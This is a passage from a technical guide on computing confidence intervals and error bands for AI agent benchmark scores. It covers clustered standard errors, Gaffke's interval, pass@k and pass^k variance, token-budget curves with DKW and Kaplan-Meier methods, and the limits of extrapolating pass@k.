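Tasks can also depend on each other, as when several bugs come from the same repository or several questions concern the same passage of text. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. The calculation subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up the differences within each cluster of related tasks, squares each cluster's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of scores. If the scores within a cluster tend to be high or low together, their differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows.

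Treating each task as a cluster of attempts gives nearly the same standard error as the t method, smaller by a factor of √((M − 1)/M) when every task has the same number of attempts. Clustering tasks by source can make a larger difference. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

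Both the clustered standard error and a bootstrap over sources need many sources. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect of having too few. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, which produces many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from a varying number of templates and checked how often 95% intervals contained the score for the full pool.

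| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ignoring templates | Coverage, bootstrap over templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The intervals that ignored templates stayed about 13.5 points wide throughout, although the spread of the score more than tripled.

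Repositories matter much less than templates. Qiu analysed 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found that differences between repositories typically explained about 3% of the variance in outcomes. Even so, a bootstrap over repositories did badly on samples of 40 tasks. Its coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one, because resampling a single repository always returns the same score.

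Qiu takes the missing information from earlier evaluations. If V tasks come from each source and results from the same source have correlation ρ, clustering multiplies the standard error by about √(1 + (V − 1)ρ). With ρ estimated from ten other submissions, intervals widened by this factor had 94% to 95% coverage on SWE-bench Verified, even for 40 tasks from one repository. The correction works for a typical submission, but ρ varies between agents, so an unusual agent may need a different factor.

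The same formula applies to repeated attempts, but the correlation is much larger. If true pass rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, two attempts at the same task have a correlation of one-third. With twenty attempts per task, the formula then multiplies the pooled standard error by 2.7, close to the 2.9 in Milletarì and Kundu's example.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model describes attempts and tasks together. Bowyer and colleagues provide a short program for one such model, written for questions grouped by passage. For agents, tasks replace passages and attempts replace questions. The model has two unknowns, the agent's overall pass rate θ and a number d that controls how similar the tasks' pass rates are. Each task's pass rate is drawn from a beta distribution with mean θ. These rates cluster tightly around θ when d is large and near 0 and 100% when d is small.

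The program draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from a broad starting distribution. It weights each pair by how probable the observed counts would be if that pair were correct, then resamples the pairs in proportion to their weights. The interval's limits are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the resampled θ values. The calculation takes a fraction of a second.

Hierarchical Bayesian models can handle unequal numbers of attempts and additional levels, such as tasks within repositories. HiBayES, a software framework from AISI, fits them to evaluation results, including those of agents. These models require more assumptions than the variance formula above, which needs only independent tasks and attempts. The Bayesian interval also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of pass rates and on the prior. With few tasks, the data can't correct a bad choice of either.

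### Intervals guaranteed at any sample size

None of these methods guarantees its coverage on a small benchmark when attempts are repeated. Clopper-Pearson does not apply to task averages, because an average over several attempts can take values between 0 and 1. Other methods need only independent scores in that range. The oldest well-known one is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a 95% interval of

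average ± √(ln 40/(2M))

For 89 tasks, the bound gives an interval of plus or minus 14.4 percentage points. It allows for the worst possible variance, so the interval is just as wide for an agent that passes every task about half the time as for one that passes each task either always or never. For the fixed benchmark, the total number of attempts, MN, can replace M, so five attempts at each of the 89 tasks give plus or minus 6.4 points.

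A much shorter interval became available in 2026. Norbert Gaffke had proposed the underlying test in 2005 without being able to prove that it always works, and Vlassis and Thomas supplied the proof. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, analyse the resulting interval. To find the lower limit, add one imaginary task with a score of 0 to the M real ones. Give the M + 1 tasks random weights that sum to 1, with every such set of weights equally likely, and compute the weighted average. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of this average over many sets of weights. The upper limit is the 97.5% quantile when the imaginary task has a score of 1. With the task averages in a NumPy array `x` and a random number generator `rng`, the code is:

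```
w = rng.exponential(size=(100_000, M + 1))
w /= w.sum(axis=1, keepdims=True)
lower = np.quantile(w[:, :M] @ x, 0.025)
upper = np.quantile(w[:, :M] @ x + w[:, M], 0.975)
```

For pass/fail scores, Gaffke's interval has exactly the same limits as Clopper and Pearson's, so it extends their method to averages. The interval is shorter when the scores vary less. The table compares average half-widths for 100 tasks. The Gaffke figures come from simulations by Ming and colleagues. The other two columns come from the formulas, using the true variance for the normal approximation.

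| Distribution of task averages | Normal approximation | Gaffke | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 100% | ±5.7 points | ±6.1 points | ±13.6 points |
| U-shaped, with most near 0 or 100% | ±6.9 points | ±7.3 points | ±13.6 points |
| Half exactly 0, half exactly 100% | ±9.8 points | ±10.1 points | ±13.6 points |

Gaffke's interval is 25% to 55% shorter than Hoeffding's in these cases, and less than half a point longer on each side than the normal approximation. For 89 tasks with U-shaped results, it would be about plus or minus 8 points, compared with 14 for Hoeffding's. Ming and colleagues also compared it with several recent guaranteed methods, and it was the shortest in every setting they tested. One of those methods also approaches the normal width on large samples. Its intervals were 1.2 to 4.4 times as wide as Gaffke's, although a coarse approximation in the simulation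 somewhat exaggerated their width.

The methods differ most clearly when there are very few tasks. For four tasks with pass rates of 100%, 60%, 20% and 0%, the t interval runs from −26% to 116% and Hoeffding's from −23% to 113%, so neither rules out any possible average. The bootstrap over tasks gives 10% to 80% but doesn't guarantee coverage. Gaffke's interval has that guarantee and is only slightly wider, at 10% to 87%.

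The guarantee still requires independent tasks. If tasks come in clusters of equal size, the evaluator can treat each cluster's average as one observation, but a benchmark with tasks from 12 repositories then has only 12 observations. Because Gaffke's interval is only slightly longer than the alternatives, it seems a good default for agent benchmarks with up to a few hundred independent tasks.

### How badly the normal approximation fails

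The most common interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With one attempt per task, this is essentially the Wald interval. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on 80,000 simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true pass rates evenly between 0 and 100%, and for each one generated 200 sets of results for benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks, with one attempt per task. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

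With 100 tasks, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Smaller benchmarks did worse, partly because of perfect and zero scores. Every possible number of passes is equally likely in this design, so half of the three-task benchmarks end in all passes or all failures. Those intervals have zero width, so coverage with three tasks cannot exceed 50%. Such results make up 18% of benchmarks with 10 tasks and 6% of those with 30. Bootstrap intervals also had coverage below 95%, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to 95% at every size.

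The comparison favors the Bayesian method because the simulation draws true pass rates from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian interval assumes, which makes the interval's average coverage correct by construction. When Bowyer and colleagues instead used true rates that clustered around particular values, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small benchmarks, which is safer than being too narrow. The problem faded as the number of tasks grew.

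A second simulation grouped the questions into clusters of varying difficulty. On small benchmarks, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave intervals with the stated coverage, and only the hierarchical Bayesian model did so across sample sizes. Results in the same cluster had a strong average correlation of about 0.6, which resembles repeated attempts at one task much more than different tasks from one repository. But Qiu's results on real benchmarks also suggest that accounting for clusters does not produce reliable intervals when there are few clusters.

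Miller defends the normal approximation because it works for any scores with finite variance as long as there are many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it is adequate with thousands of questions, but they object that nobody can say in advance how many are enough, and that better methods take no more effort. At intermediate sizes, the choice of method makes little difference. For 137 passes on HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 problems, the normal interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%. Pooling repeated attempts is a much bigger mistake. In Milletarì and Kundu's example, it made the interval about three times too narrow.

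The choice of formula matters on very small benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for a 20-task LangChain test of tool use, in which agents type words using a separate tool for each of the 26 letters. Some normal intervals extended outside the range from 0 to 100%, and others had zero width. The same problems can occur when evaluators divide a large benchmark into categories and plot a curve for each, because each point may average only 15 or 20 tasks.

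## Error bars along a curve of attempts or tokens

All twenty points on a pass@k curve from k = 1 to k = 20 come from the same attempts, so if the agent got lucky on those attempts, most of the curve is too high. An evaluator therefore has to choose between a pointwise error band, which has its stated coverage at each point separately, and a simultaneous band, which has it for the whole curve at once and is usually wider.

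### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent passes c of N attempts at a task. The standard estimates count sets of k attempts, so k can't exceed N:

pass@k: 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k)
pass^k: (c choose k) / (N choose k)

The fraction in the pass@k formula is the share of sets of k attempts that contain only failures, and the pass^k formula gives the share that contain only passes. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced the pass@k estimate in 2021 for models that write code, and Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced the pass^k estimate in 2024 for agents that use tools and talk to users. Both estimates are unbiased, which means that over many repetitions of the evaluation they average 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pᵏ, respectively, where p is the true pass rate.

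Putting the observed pass rate c/N into those two expressions gives a "plug-in" estimate, which is biased because it can use the same attempt more than once. Task B in the invented table had three passes in five attempts, so the plug-in estimate of pass^2 is 0.6² = 36%, but only three of the ten pairs of different attempts, or 30%, contain two passes. Squaring 3/5 counts 25 ordered pairs, including five that match an attempt with itself, and a pass matched with itself always counts as two passes. Plug-in estimates are therefore too high on average for pass^k and too low for pass@k.

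*QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, rejects the plug-in formula for pass@k partly because of its "excessive variance", but the formula's bias can be the larger problem. For a task with a true pass rate of 5% and 20 attempts, the true pass@10 is 40.1%. The plug-in estimate averages 33.6% with a standard error of 28 points, while the unbiased estimate averages 40.1% with a standard error of 32 points. For this one task, the plug-in estimate is typically closer to the truth. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, however, both standard errors shrink to about 3 points, while the plug-in estimate is still 6.5 points too low on average.

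### The variance of the estimates

Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the unbiased estimates. For pass^k it is

variance = Σ w(r) × (p²ᵏ⁻ʳ − p²ᵏ), summed over r = 1 to k
w(r) = (k choose r) × (N − k choose k − r) / (N choose k)

Here w(r) is the probability that two randomly chosen sets of k attempts have exactly r attempts in common. The estimate is an average over all the sets, so its variance is the average covariance between two sets. Sets with no attempts in common are independent and add nothing to the variance. Two sets that share r attempts contain only 2k − r distinct attempts, so the chance that both sets are all passes is p²ᵏ⁻ʳ instead of p²ᵏ. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k.

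With five attempts and k = 2, two random pairs share no attempt 30% of the time, one attempt 60% of the time and both attempts 10% of the time. If the true pass rate is 60%, the standard error of the pass^2 estimate is 27 percentage points.

The obvious substitute for the unknown p is c/N, but this gives a standard error of zero when a task has no successes or no failures, for the same reason the Wald interval has zero width there. A pass@k plot for a hard benchmark may include many such tasks.

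scorio, a Python package, avoids the zero by giving each task's pass rate a Bayesian prior. Its default prior treats all pass rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which has a large effect at high k. A task with no passes in 20 attempts gets an estimated pass@10 of 32%. If half the tasks on a benchmark were impossible, this would add about 16 points to the average. Anyone using the package for a hard benchmark should choose a prior that puts more weight on pass rates near zero.

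### An exact band for one task

For a single task, the Clopper-Pearson interval solves the problem. Both pass@k and pass^k rise steadily with p, so an interval for p from L to U converts directly:

pass@k: 1 − (1 − L)ᵏ to 1 − (1 − U)ᵏ
pass^k: Lᵏ to Uᵏ

If the interval for p contains the true pass rate, the converted limits contain the true value at every k. The limits therefore form a simultaneous band with at least 95% coverage, which doesn't need to be widened for the number of points. The table below shows the band for one success in 20 attempts.

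| k | Estimated pass@k | Exact 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 5 | 25% | 0.6% to 76.1% |
| 10 | 50% | 1.3% to 94.3% |
| 20 | 100% | 2.5% to 99.7% |

The data barely constrain the true value at k = 10, although the plotted estimate of 50% looks like a substantial finding. At k = 20 the estimate lies outside the band. The formula returns 100% there because the only set of 20 attempts contains a success, but no pass rate in the interval makes success in 20 attempts certain.

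Reliability claims have the same weakness. An agent that passes five of five attempts has an estimated pass^5 of 100%, but the lower confidence limit is 2.5%, the same as for one success in one trial, because five attempts provide just one observation of five passes in a row. The agent would need 143 successes in a row to show with one-sided 95% confidence that its pass^5 is above 90%.

### Averages over many tasks

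The conversion doesn't work for a benchmark average, because it assumes that every task has the same pass rate, and tasks differ in difficulty. For the invented table, converting the Clopper-Pearson interval for all 20 attempts would put pass@5 between 73% and 99.7%. For a given mean pass rate, differences between tasks lower the average pass@k and raise the average pass^k.

The remedy is to calculate the unbiased estimate for each task first and then treat these M numbers like any other task scores. For a claim about new tasks, they are independent values between 0 and 1 whose expected value is the pass@k being estimated, so the t interval and Gaffke's interval both apply, and Gaffke's guarantee still holds. A bootstrap over tasks also works. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business workflows called Thinkingbox, uses this bootstrap for its pass@1 intervals,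 with 20 attempts per task.

When k equals N, each task's estimate is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the agent ever passed it. The number of solved tasks is then binomial, so the Clopper-Pearson interval is exact again. If the agent solves three out of four tasks, the interval for pass@5 is 19% to 99%. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) uses the same count to get a valid but wide interval for k larger than the number of attempts run.

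For a claim about the same tasks, only rerun noise matters. If N is at least 2k, there is an unbiased estimate of each task's variance. For pass^k it is

[(c choose k) / (N choose k)]² − (c choose 2k) / (N choose 2k)

For pass@k, the number of failures replaces c. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the per-task variances, divided by M. In the invented table, pass@2 is 57.5%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points if the same four tasks are rerun and 23 points if new tasks are drawn.

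When there are very few attempts per task, a model of how pass rates vary across tasks can partly make up for the missing data. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of beta distributions to the results, calculates pass^k from the fitted mixture and adds an approximate interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side. As with other hierarchical models, the accuracy of the estimates depends on whether the assumed shape of the distribution is right.

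### Neighbouring points and the right end

When ten points on a smooth pass@k curve lie above a rival's, they may be closer to one piece of evidence than ten, because they are all estimated from the same attempts. For the task with a 5% pass rate and 20 attempts, the estimates of pass@5 and pass@10 have a correlation of 0.98. A single lucky pass on a task with no other successes raises its estimate by 5 points at k = 1, 25 points at k = 5 and 50 points at k = 10. The formula makes the curve smooth, so smoothness is little evidence that the estimates are accurate.

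Noise also grows with k for tasks like this one. The standard error of its pass@k estimate is 5 points at k = 1, 20 at k = 5, 32 at k = 10 and 48 at k = 20. This happens because the sets of k attempts overlap more as k approaches N, and at k = N there is only one set. Tasks that the agent usually passes add little noise at high k, since their pass@k soon settles near 100%. But whether the curve is still rising depends on the hard tasks, so the noise is worst where readers look for a plateau. For pass^k, the tasks that an agent almost always passes cause the most noise at high k.

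A common rule is to run two to four times as many attempts as the largest k on the plot. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports this rule with a worst-case calculation for text-generating models, which assumes that every problem has the pass rate at which the estimate is noisiest. For the 164 problems of HumanEval, the 95% margin is ±5.0 points with 2k attempts and ±3.4 points with 4k. By the same calculation, it would be ±7.7 points with only k attempts.

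Fang and colleagues conclude that the rule effectively isolates their results from sampling noise, which seems too strong for small benchmarks. On the 30 problems of a mathematics competition, the worst-case margin with 4k attempts is still ±7.9 points, larger than the 3.4 points by which their method beats one model's default on the 2024 edition. The margins also cover only variation between reruns.

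For an average over tasks, a bootstrap can also produce an approximate simultaneous band. Each resample of the tasks gives a curve, and the evaluator records its largest distance from the original curve, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these distances replaces 1.96 as the multiplier. On a small benchmark, choosing a few values of k in advance and splitting the 5% error allowance between them is safer. For example, five Gaffke intervals at 99% confidence will all be correct together at least 95% of the time.

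### Token budgets

A curve of success against tokens is the cumulative distribution of the number of tokens an attempt uses before its first success. That number is infinite for an attempt that never succeeds.

For a budget chosen in advance, the number of independent attempts that have succeeded by then is binomial. If 50 of 100 attempts have succeeded by a million tokens, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 40% to 60%. Repeating this at every budget gives a pointwise band, which has a greater than 5% chance of missing the true curve somewhere.

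The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives a simultaneous band. Its three authors proved the original version in 1956, and Pascal Massart found the best possible constant in 1990. With at least 95% probability, the true curve lies everywhere within

observed curve ± √(ln 40 / (2n))

where n is the number of independent attempts. The margin is ±13.6 points for 100 attempts, and narrowing it to ±5 points would take 738. The formula is the same as Hoeffding's for a single average, so covering the entire curve costs nothing extra by that standard. The band is wasteful near the bottom and top of the plot, though. When 5 of 100 attempts have succeeded, the DKW band runs from 0% to 18.6%, compared with 1.6% to 11.3% for the pointwise interval.

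The simultaneous band is the right choice if someone picks the budget after looking at the curve, for example because the curve seems to flatten there. The band also gives a confidence interval for the number of tokens the agent needs to reach a 50% success rate. This interval runs from the budget where the band's upper edge crosses 50% to the budget where its lower edge does.

As with averages, five attempts at each of 20 tasks don't count as 100 independent attempts for a claim about new tasks. A bootstrap can approximately account for the repeated attempts by resampling tasks and keeping the token counts of all attempts at each sampled task.

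Using long runs to estimate performance at smaller budgets also assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way with a smaller budget. This is reasonable if the agent doesn't know its budget. An agent that sees a countdown may hurry when the limit is low, so the first million tokens of a long run may differ from a run limited to one million.

### Attempts that stopped at different budgets

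Attempts sometimes end at different points for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a server failure or a change in the evaluator's limits. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task. Two succeed within 200,000 tokens, and a server failure ends three others at 500,000. Of the remaining five, one succeeds at 1 million tokens, one at 2 million, and three reach 5 million without success. Counting the interrupted attempts as failures gives a success rate of 40%, which is too low. Dropping them gives 57%, which is too high, because the attempts that succeeded early had finished before the server failure could interrupt them.

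The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, takes each attempt into account for as long as it ran. At every success, it multiplies the share still unsolved by the fraction of running attempts that did not succeed at that moment:

9/10 × 8/9 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 48%

The estimated success rate at 5 million tokens is therefore 52%. Greenwood's formula, the usual choice with this method, gives a standard error of 19 percentage points. With so few attempts, an interval of two standard errors on each side is only approximate, for the same reasons as the Wald interval.

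Kaplan-Meier assumes that interrupted attempts had the same prospects as those that continued. If the evaluator stops agents that look stuck, or the agent gives up, this assumption fails and the attempt should count as a failure from then on. Limits that vary by task cause a similar problem. The leaderboard for TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, allows 10 minutes for some tasks and up to 3.3 hours for others. If harder tasks get more time, pooling all attempts would mix up the effects of difficulty and budget, so the evaluator has to apply Kaplan-Meier to each task separately and then average the results. When every attempt has the same limit, no correction is necessary and the curve ends at that limit.

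### The AI Security Institute's budget curves

The June 2026 study by McFadyen and colleagues at AISI shows how much these choices matter. Its main experiment tests six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, and the study also reuses earlier results from two cybersecurity tests. Each model made five attempts per task without feedback and five in which it was told after each answer whether that answer was correct. An attempt could include up to 999 answers. The curve counts an attempt as a success from its first correct answer onward, even if a model without feedback later changes its answer.

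The table shows the average gains across the six models when the budget is raised from a typical published level to the study's limit. The last column is each gain multiplied by the number of attempts.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Budget increase (tokens) | Average gain, in points | Attempts that first succeeded in the added range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 84 of 720 |
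| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 712 of 6,000 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 65 of 5,160 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 16 of 6,000 |

The paper never defines the number after the ± sign. It is most likely the standard deviation across the six models, but a 95% t interval for their average gain would be almost exactly as long. It can't be a standard error across models. The curves never fall, so no model can have a negative gain, and the standard error of six non-negative numbers can't exceed their average. For SWE-Bench Pro, the number after the ± sign does exceed the average, with unrounded values of 0.27 ± 0.31.

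On either reading, the ± describes differences between models and leaves out the uncertainty from having only 12 FrontierMath tasks. Each task accounts for 60 attempts, so two tasks could have supplied all 84 late successes. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that single tasks can sway their FrontierMath results. The extra tokens did make a difference, even though the range 11.7 ± 11.0 extends almost to zero, because 84 attempts succeeded only after the first million tokens.

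The caption of the main graph, which has a separate curve for each model, mentions no error bands. The bands in the graphs of repeated answers and parallel attempts show one standard error across models, so they don't show how precisely the study measured any one model. Rerun noise alone could reach about ±13 points for a single FrontierMath curve based on 60 attempts, and ±4.4 points for 100 tasks and 500 attempts. For a claim about new mathematics problems, a DKW band based on one attempt at each of 12 tasks would be ±39 points.

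Missing error bands matter most when readers judge whether a curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve's growth weak if it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. A doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so the threshold is a rise of about 0.3 points. On a curve of 500 attempts, each late success adds 0.2 points, so a second one is enough to change the result from flattened to still rising. On a FrontierMath curve, a single late success is enough to count as growth.

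Even a curve that ends flat is weak evidence of a plateau. If none of 500 attempts succeeds during the last doubling, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit still allows growth of 2.4 points per tenfold increase. With 60 attempts, it allows almost 20 points. The study found the least structured pattern of plateaus on SWE-Bench Pro, as one would expect if one or two attempts often decide the plateau label. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the cybersecurity challenges, and chance is a less plausible explanation for such consistent results.

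AISI plans to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the difficulty of the tasks a model can solve has stopped rising. This check would need both a flat-looking curve and an upper limit on the remaining growth.

The study's comparison of long and parallel attempts estimates pass@10, the right end of the pass@k curve, from at most ten attempts per task, so every task's estimate is 0 or 100%. On FrontierMath, splitting the full budget between ten attempts instead of using it all on one raised the average score from 62.5% to 65.3%. Each task there counts for 8.3 points of a model's score, so the difference is very weak evidence about which strategy is better.

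### Best-of-k curves for graded scores

For tasks with graded scores, such as the speed of a program, the natural counterpart of pass@k is the expected best score among k attempts. Jesse Dodge and colleagues popularized such curves in their 2019 paper *Show Your Work*. They wanted researchers to report how the best result depended on the number of training configurations tried, because a large search can make a mediocre method look good.

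Dodge and colleagues' estimate drew the k results with replacement, like the plug-in formula for pass@k. With scores of 10, 20 and 60, the three pairs have best scores of 20, 60 and 60, which average 46.7. Drawing with replacement gives 41.1, because a low score can be paired with itself. In 2020 Raphael Tang and colleagues criticized the estimate for this downward bias, proposed the version without replacement and found that bootstrap intervals for the curve performed poorly. A bootstrap sample cannot contain a score higher than the best one observed, which is a serious limitation when estimating a maximum. Dodge and colleagues replied in 2021 that the unbiased estimate had the highest variance and that the biased ones led to fewer wrong conclusions about which of two models was better. The pass@10 example above involves the same trade-off between bias and variance, and averaging over many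 tasks again favors the unbiased estimate.

For a single task, the DKW band is an alternative to the bootstrap. It gives upper and lower bounds on the share of attempts that score at most x, for every x. Raising those bounds to the power k gives bounds on the share of best-of-k results that score at most x, and these hold for all k at once.

For long agent runs, the horizontal axis is usually tokens and the curve shows the best score so far. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied four agents on 14 tasks, with five runs per agent and task and up to 100 million tokens per run. Because the tasks use different scales, they converted the scores to Elo ratings, the chess system based on who beats whom. They computed pointwise bands by resampling whole runs with the tasks fixed, so the bands cover only the noise from rerunning agents on the same tasks. When rating one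 agent at different budgets, they left out comparisons between points in the same run, because the best score so far can't fall and those comparisons would make the curve rise even if the agent had learned nothing.

They also tested how to divide 100 million tokens between runs. On a shape-packing puzzle, three runs beat one long run by 264 Elo points, with a 90% interval of 135 to 412. On a second task, the results for one, two and three runs were statistically indistinguishable. The single-run curves for these two tasks start with 50 runs at small budgets, but only five or six continue to 100 million tokens. A plot of such data should show how many runs each part of the curve is based on, because the line alone doesn't show that the number drops.

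## Fitted curves and extrapolation

Evaluators often fit a curve to their measurements to smooth them or to predict success at an effort they can't afford to test. The band around the curve shows how much it would vary if someone repeated the experiment and fitted the same formula again. It doesn't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong. Within the range of the data, readers can usually spot a wrong formula because its curve misses the points. Beyond that range, two formulas that fit the data equally well can make very different predictions. More data of the same kind would narrow the band around each curve, but the predictions would still differ.

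### From a few attempts to a thousand

The best-known extrapolations concern pass@k. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from language models and found that the share of problems solved at least once often kept rising over the whole range. They fitted an "exponentiated power law":

pass@k ≈ exp(−a × k⁻ᵇ)

Here a and b are positive numbers estimated from the data. Once most problems are solved, the formula implies that every tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining failure rate by the same factor.

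For a single task with pass rate p, the probability of k failures in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained in 2025 that the average failure rate across tasks falls more slowly because the easier tasks get solved, and the failures that remain come from tasks with pass rates close to zero. If the share of tasks with a pass rate below x is proportional to xᵅ for small x, the average failure rate eventually falls as k⁻ᵅ. If pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, α is 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1).

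Later that year Joshua Kazdan and colleagues criticized the common ways of fitting these curves. They proposed assuming that pass rates follow a beta distribution and estimating its two parameters from the number of successes on each task, which then follows a "beta-binomial" distribution. They also gave hard tasks more attempts than easy ones.

All these forecasts depend on how many tasks have pass rates near zero, which is hard to estimate from a few attempts per task. If an agent's pass rate on a task is 1 in 500, it has a 97% chance of failing all of its first 16 attempts, so the task will usually look impossible at that point. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent has an 86% chance of solving it at least once.

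### Why more tasks don't help

Singh and Singh prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that an evaluator with n attempts per task generally cannot determine pass@k for any k above n, no matter how many tasks they add.

When each task is attempted n times, the data are the shares of tasks with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n successes. Each share is the average over tasks of a polynomial of degree n in the task's pass rate p. Even with unlimited tasks, one could therefore learn only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, called the first n moments of the pass rates. The failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ, which expands into powers of p up to pᵏ. The first n moments are enough to calculate it if k is at most n. If k is larger, it also depends on higher moments that the experiment didn't measure. Measuring those requires more attempts per task, because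 adding tasks only makes the estimates of the first n moments more precise.

Two pools of tasks can give the same results with a few attempts per task and very different results with many. Suppose pass rates in one pool are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, while in a second pool half the tasks have a pass rate of about 21.1% and half have one of about 78.9% ((3 ± √3)/6). With three attempts per task, both pools are expected to produce 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes on a quarter of the tasks each, so these counts can't distinguish the pools, even with a million tasks. After 100 attempts per task, however, about 1% of the first pool would still be unsolved, compared with about one task in 40 billion in the second. Singh and Singh construct a similar pair for 64 attempts. In another of their pairs, the counts are identical although α is 1 in one pool and 2 in the other, so the counts don't determine the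 exponent in Schaeffer's explanation either.

Exceptions occur when the moments lie on the boundary of their possible values. With two attempts per task, for instance, if the average of p² equals the square of the average of p, every task must have the same pass rate. If the average of p² equals the average of p, every pass rate must be 0 or 100%. In both cases only one distribution fits, so pass@k is known for every k. Results from a finite benchmark can't prove that such a case holds, though, because a task with no successes may still have a small positive pass rate.

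The theorem concerns tasks drawn from a pool. On a fixed benchmark, each task's pass rate determines its pass@k for every k, and the evaluator can estimate that rate by repeating the task. This helps little in practice because measuring a rate near zero takes a great many attempts.

### A test on 10,000 attempts per task

To see how much this matters on real data, Singh and Singh used Bradley Brown and colleagues' published results for two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 model. The results covered 127 to 140 problems from each of MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school mathematics) and CodeContests (programming). Singh and Singh treated each problem's success rate over 10,000 attempts as its true pass rate. They then calculated what an evaluator with only 16 or 64 attempts per problem, but unlimited problems of the same kinds, could conclude about the failure rate after 1,000 attempts.

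| Problems and model | Failure rate at k = 1,000 | Possible range, n = 16 | Upper limit ÷ lower limit, n = 16 | Possible range, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8 billion parameters | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 183 | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| MATH, 70 billion | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 2,612 | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| GSM8K, 70 billion | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 2.2 | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, 70 billion | 71% | 50% to 78% | 1.5 | 71% |

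The factor is largest for the 70-billion-parameter model on MATH, where pass@1,000 could be anywhere from 92.4% to almost 100%, a range of under 8 percentage points. On CodeContests, the factor is only 1.5 but the range is 27 points. The factor matters more when failures are the concern, and the range in points matters more for a benchmark score.

With 64 attempts, the ranges shrink to almost nothing, partly because the calculation assumes unlimited problems. The GSM8K result also depends heavily on luck. One problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts, accounts for all the failures there. It is easy to separate from the others because they all have pass rates above 20%.

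Singh and Singh also fitted the beta-binomial model to the 64-attempt counts, after adjusting the observed pass rates slightly so that none was exactly zero. It overestimated the failure rate on MATH, forecasting 8.7% instead of 6.6% for the smaller model and 4.3% instead of 3.0% for the larger one. On GSM8K it forecast 0.001% instead of 0.21%, because a smooth beta distribution cannot represent one very hard problem among many easy ones. On CodeContests it forecast 72% instead of 68%, but this comparison depends on the adjustment, because the evaluated model never solved 87 of the 140 problems. Without the adjustment, the failure rate is 71%.

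A confidence band does not account for errors like these. The fits used the exact count distributions, so they had no noise from a limited number of problems. A conventional confidence interval around each forecast would have had zero width and missed the actual value.

### A guaranteed range, and the case for forecasts

An evaluator who doesn't trust any formula can use an exact bound from the same paper. Suppose 40 of 100 independently drawn tasks show no success in 10 attempts. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of such tasks in the pool is 30.3% to 50.3%. If a and b are its limits, the failure rate after k attempts lies between a^(k/n) and b with at least 95% confidence. For k = 100, the exponent is 10:

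0.303¹⁰ ≈ 0.000007 ≤ failure rate ≤ 0.503

Pass@100 lies between about 0.50 and 1. It can't be lower because extra attempts can't turn a solved task into an unsolved one, and it would be about 0.50 if every task unsolved after 10 attempts were impossible. It would be close to 1 if all tasks had the same pass rate, because repeated attempts would then solve nearly all of them.

Adding tasks would not narrow this range much. If exactly 40% of an unlimited pool of tasks failed all 10 attempts, the bound would still allow a pass@100 anywhere from 60% to 99.99%. The bound uses only the tasks with no successes, so using the success counts from all tasks could narrow the range further. Singh and Singh outline such a method but did not implement it.

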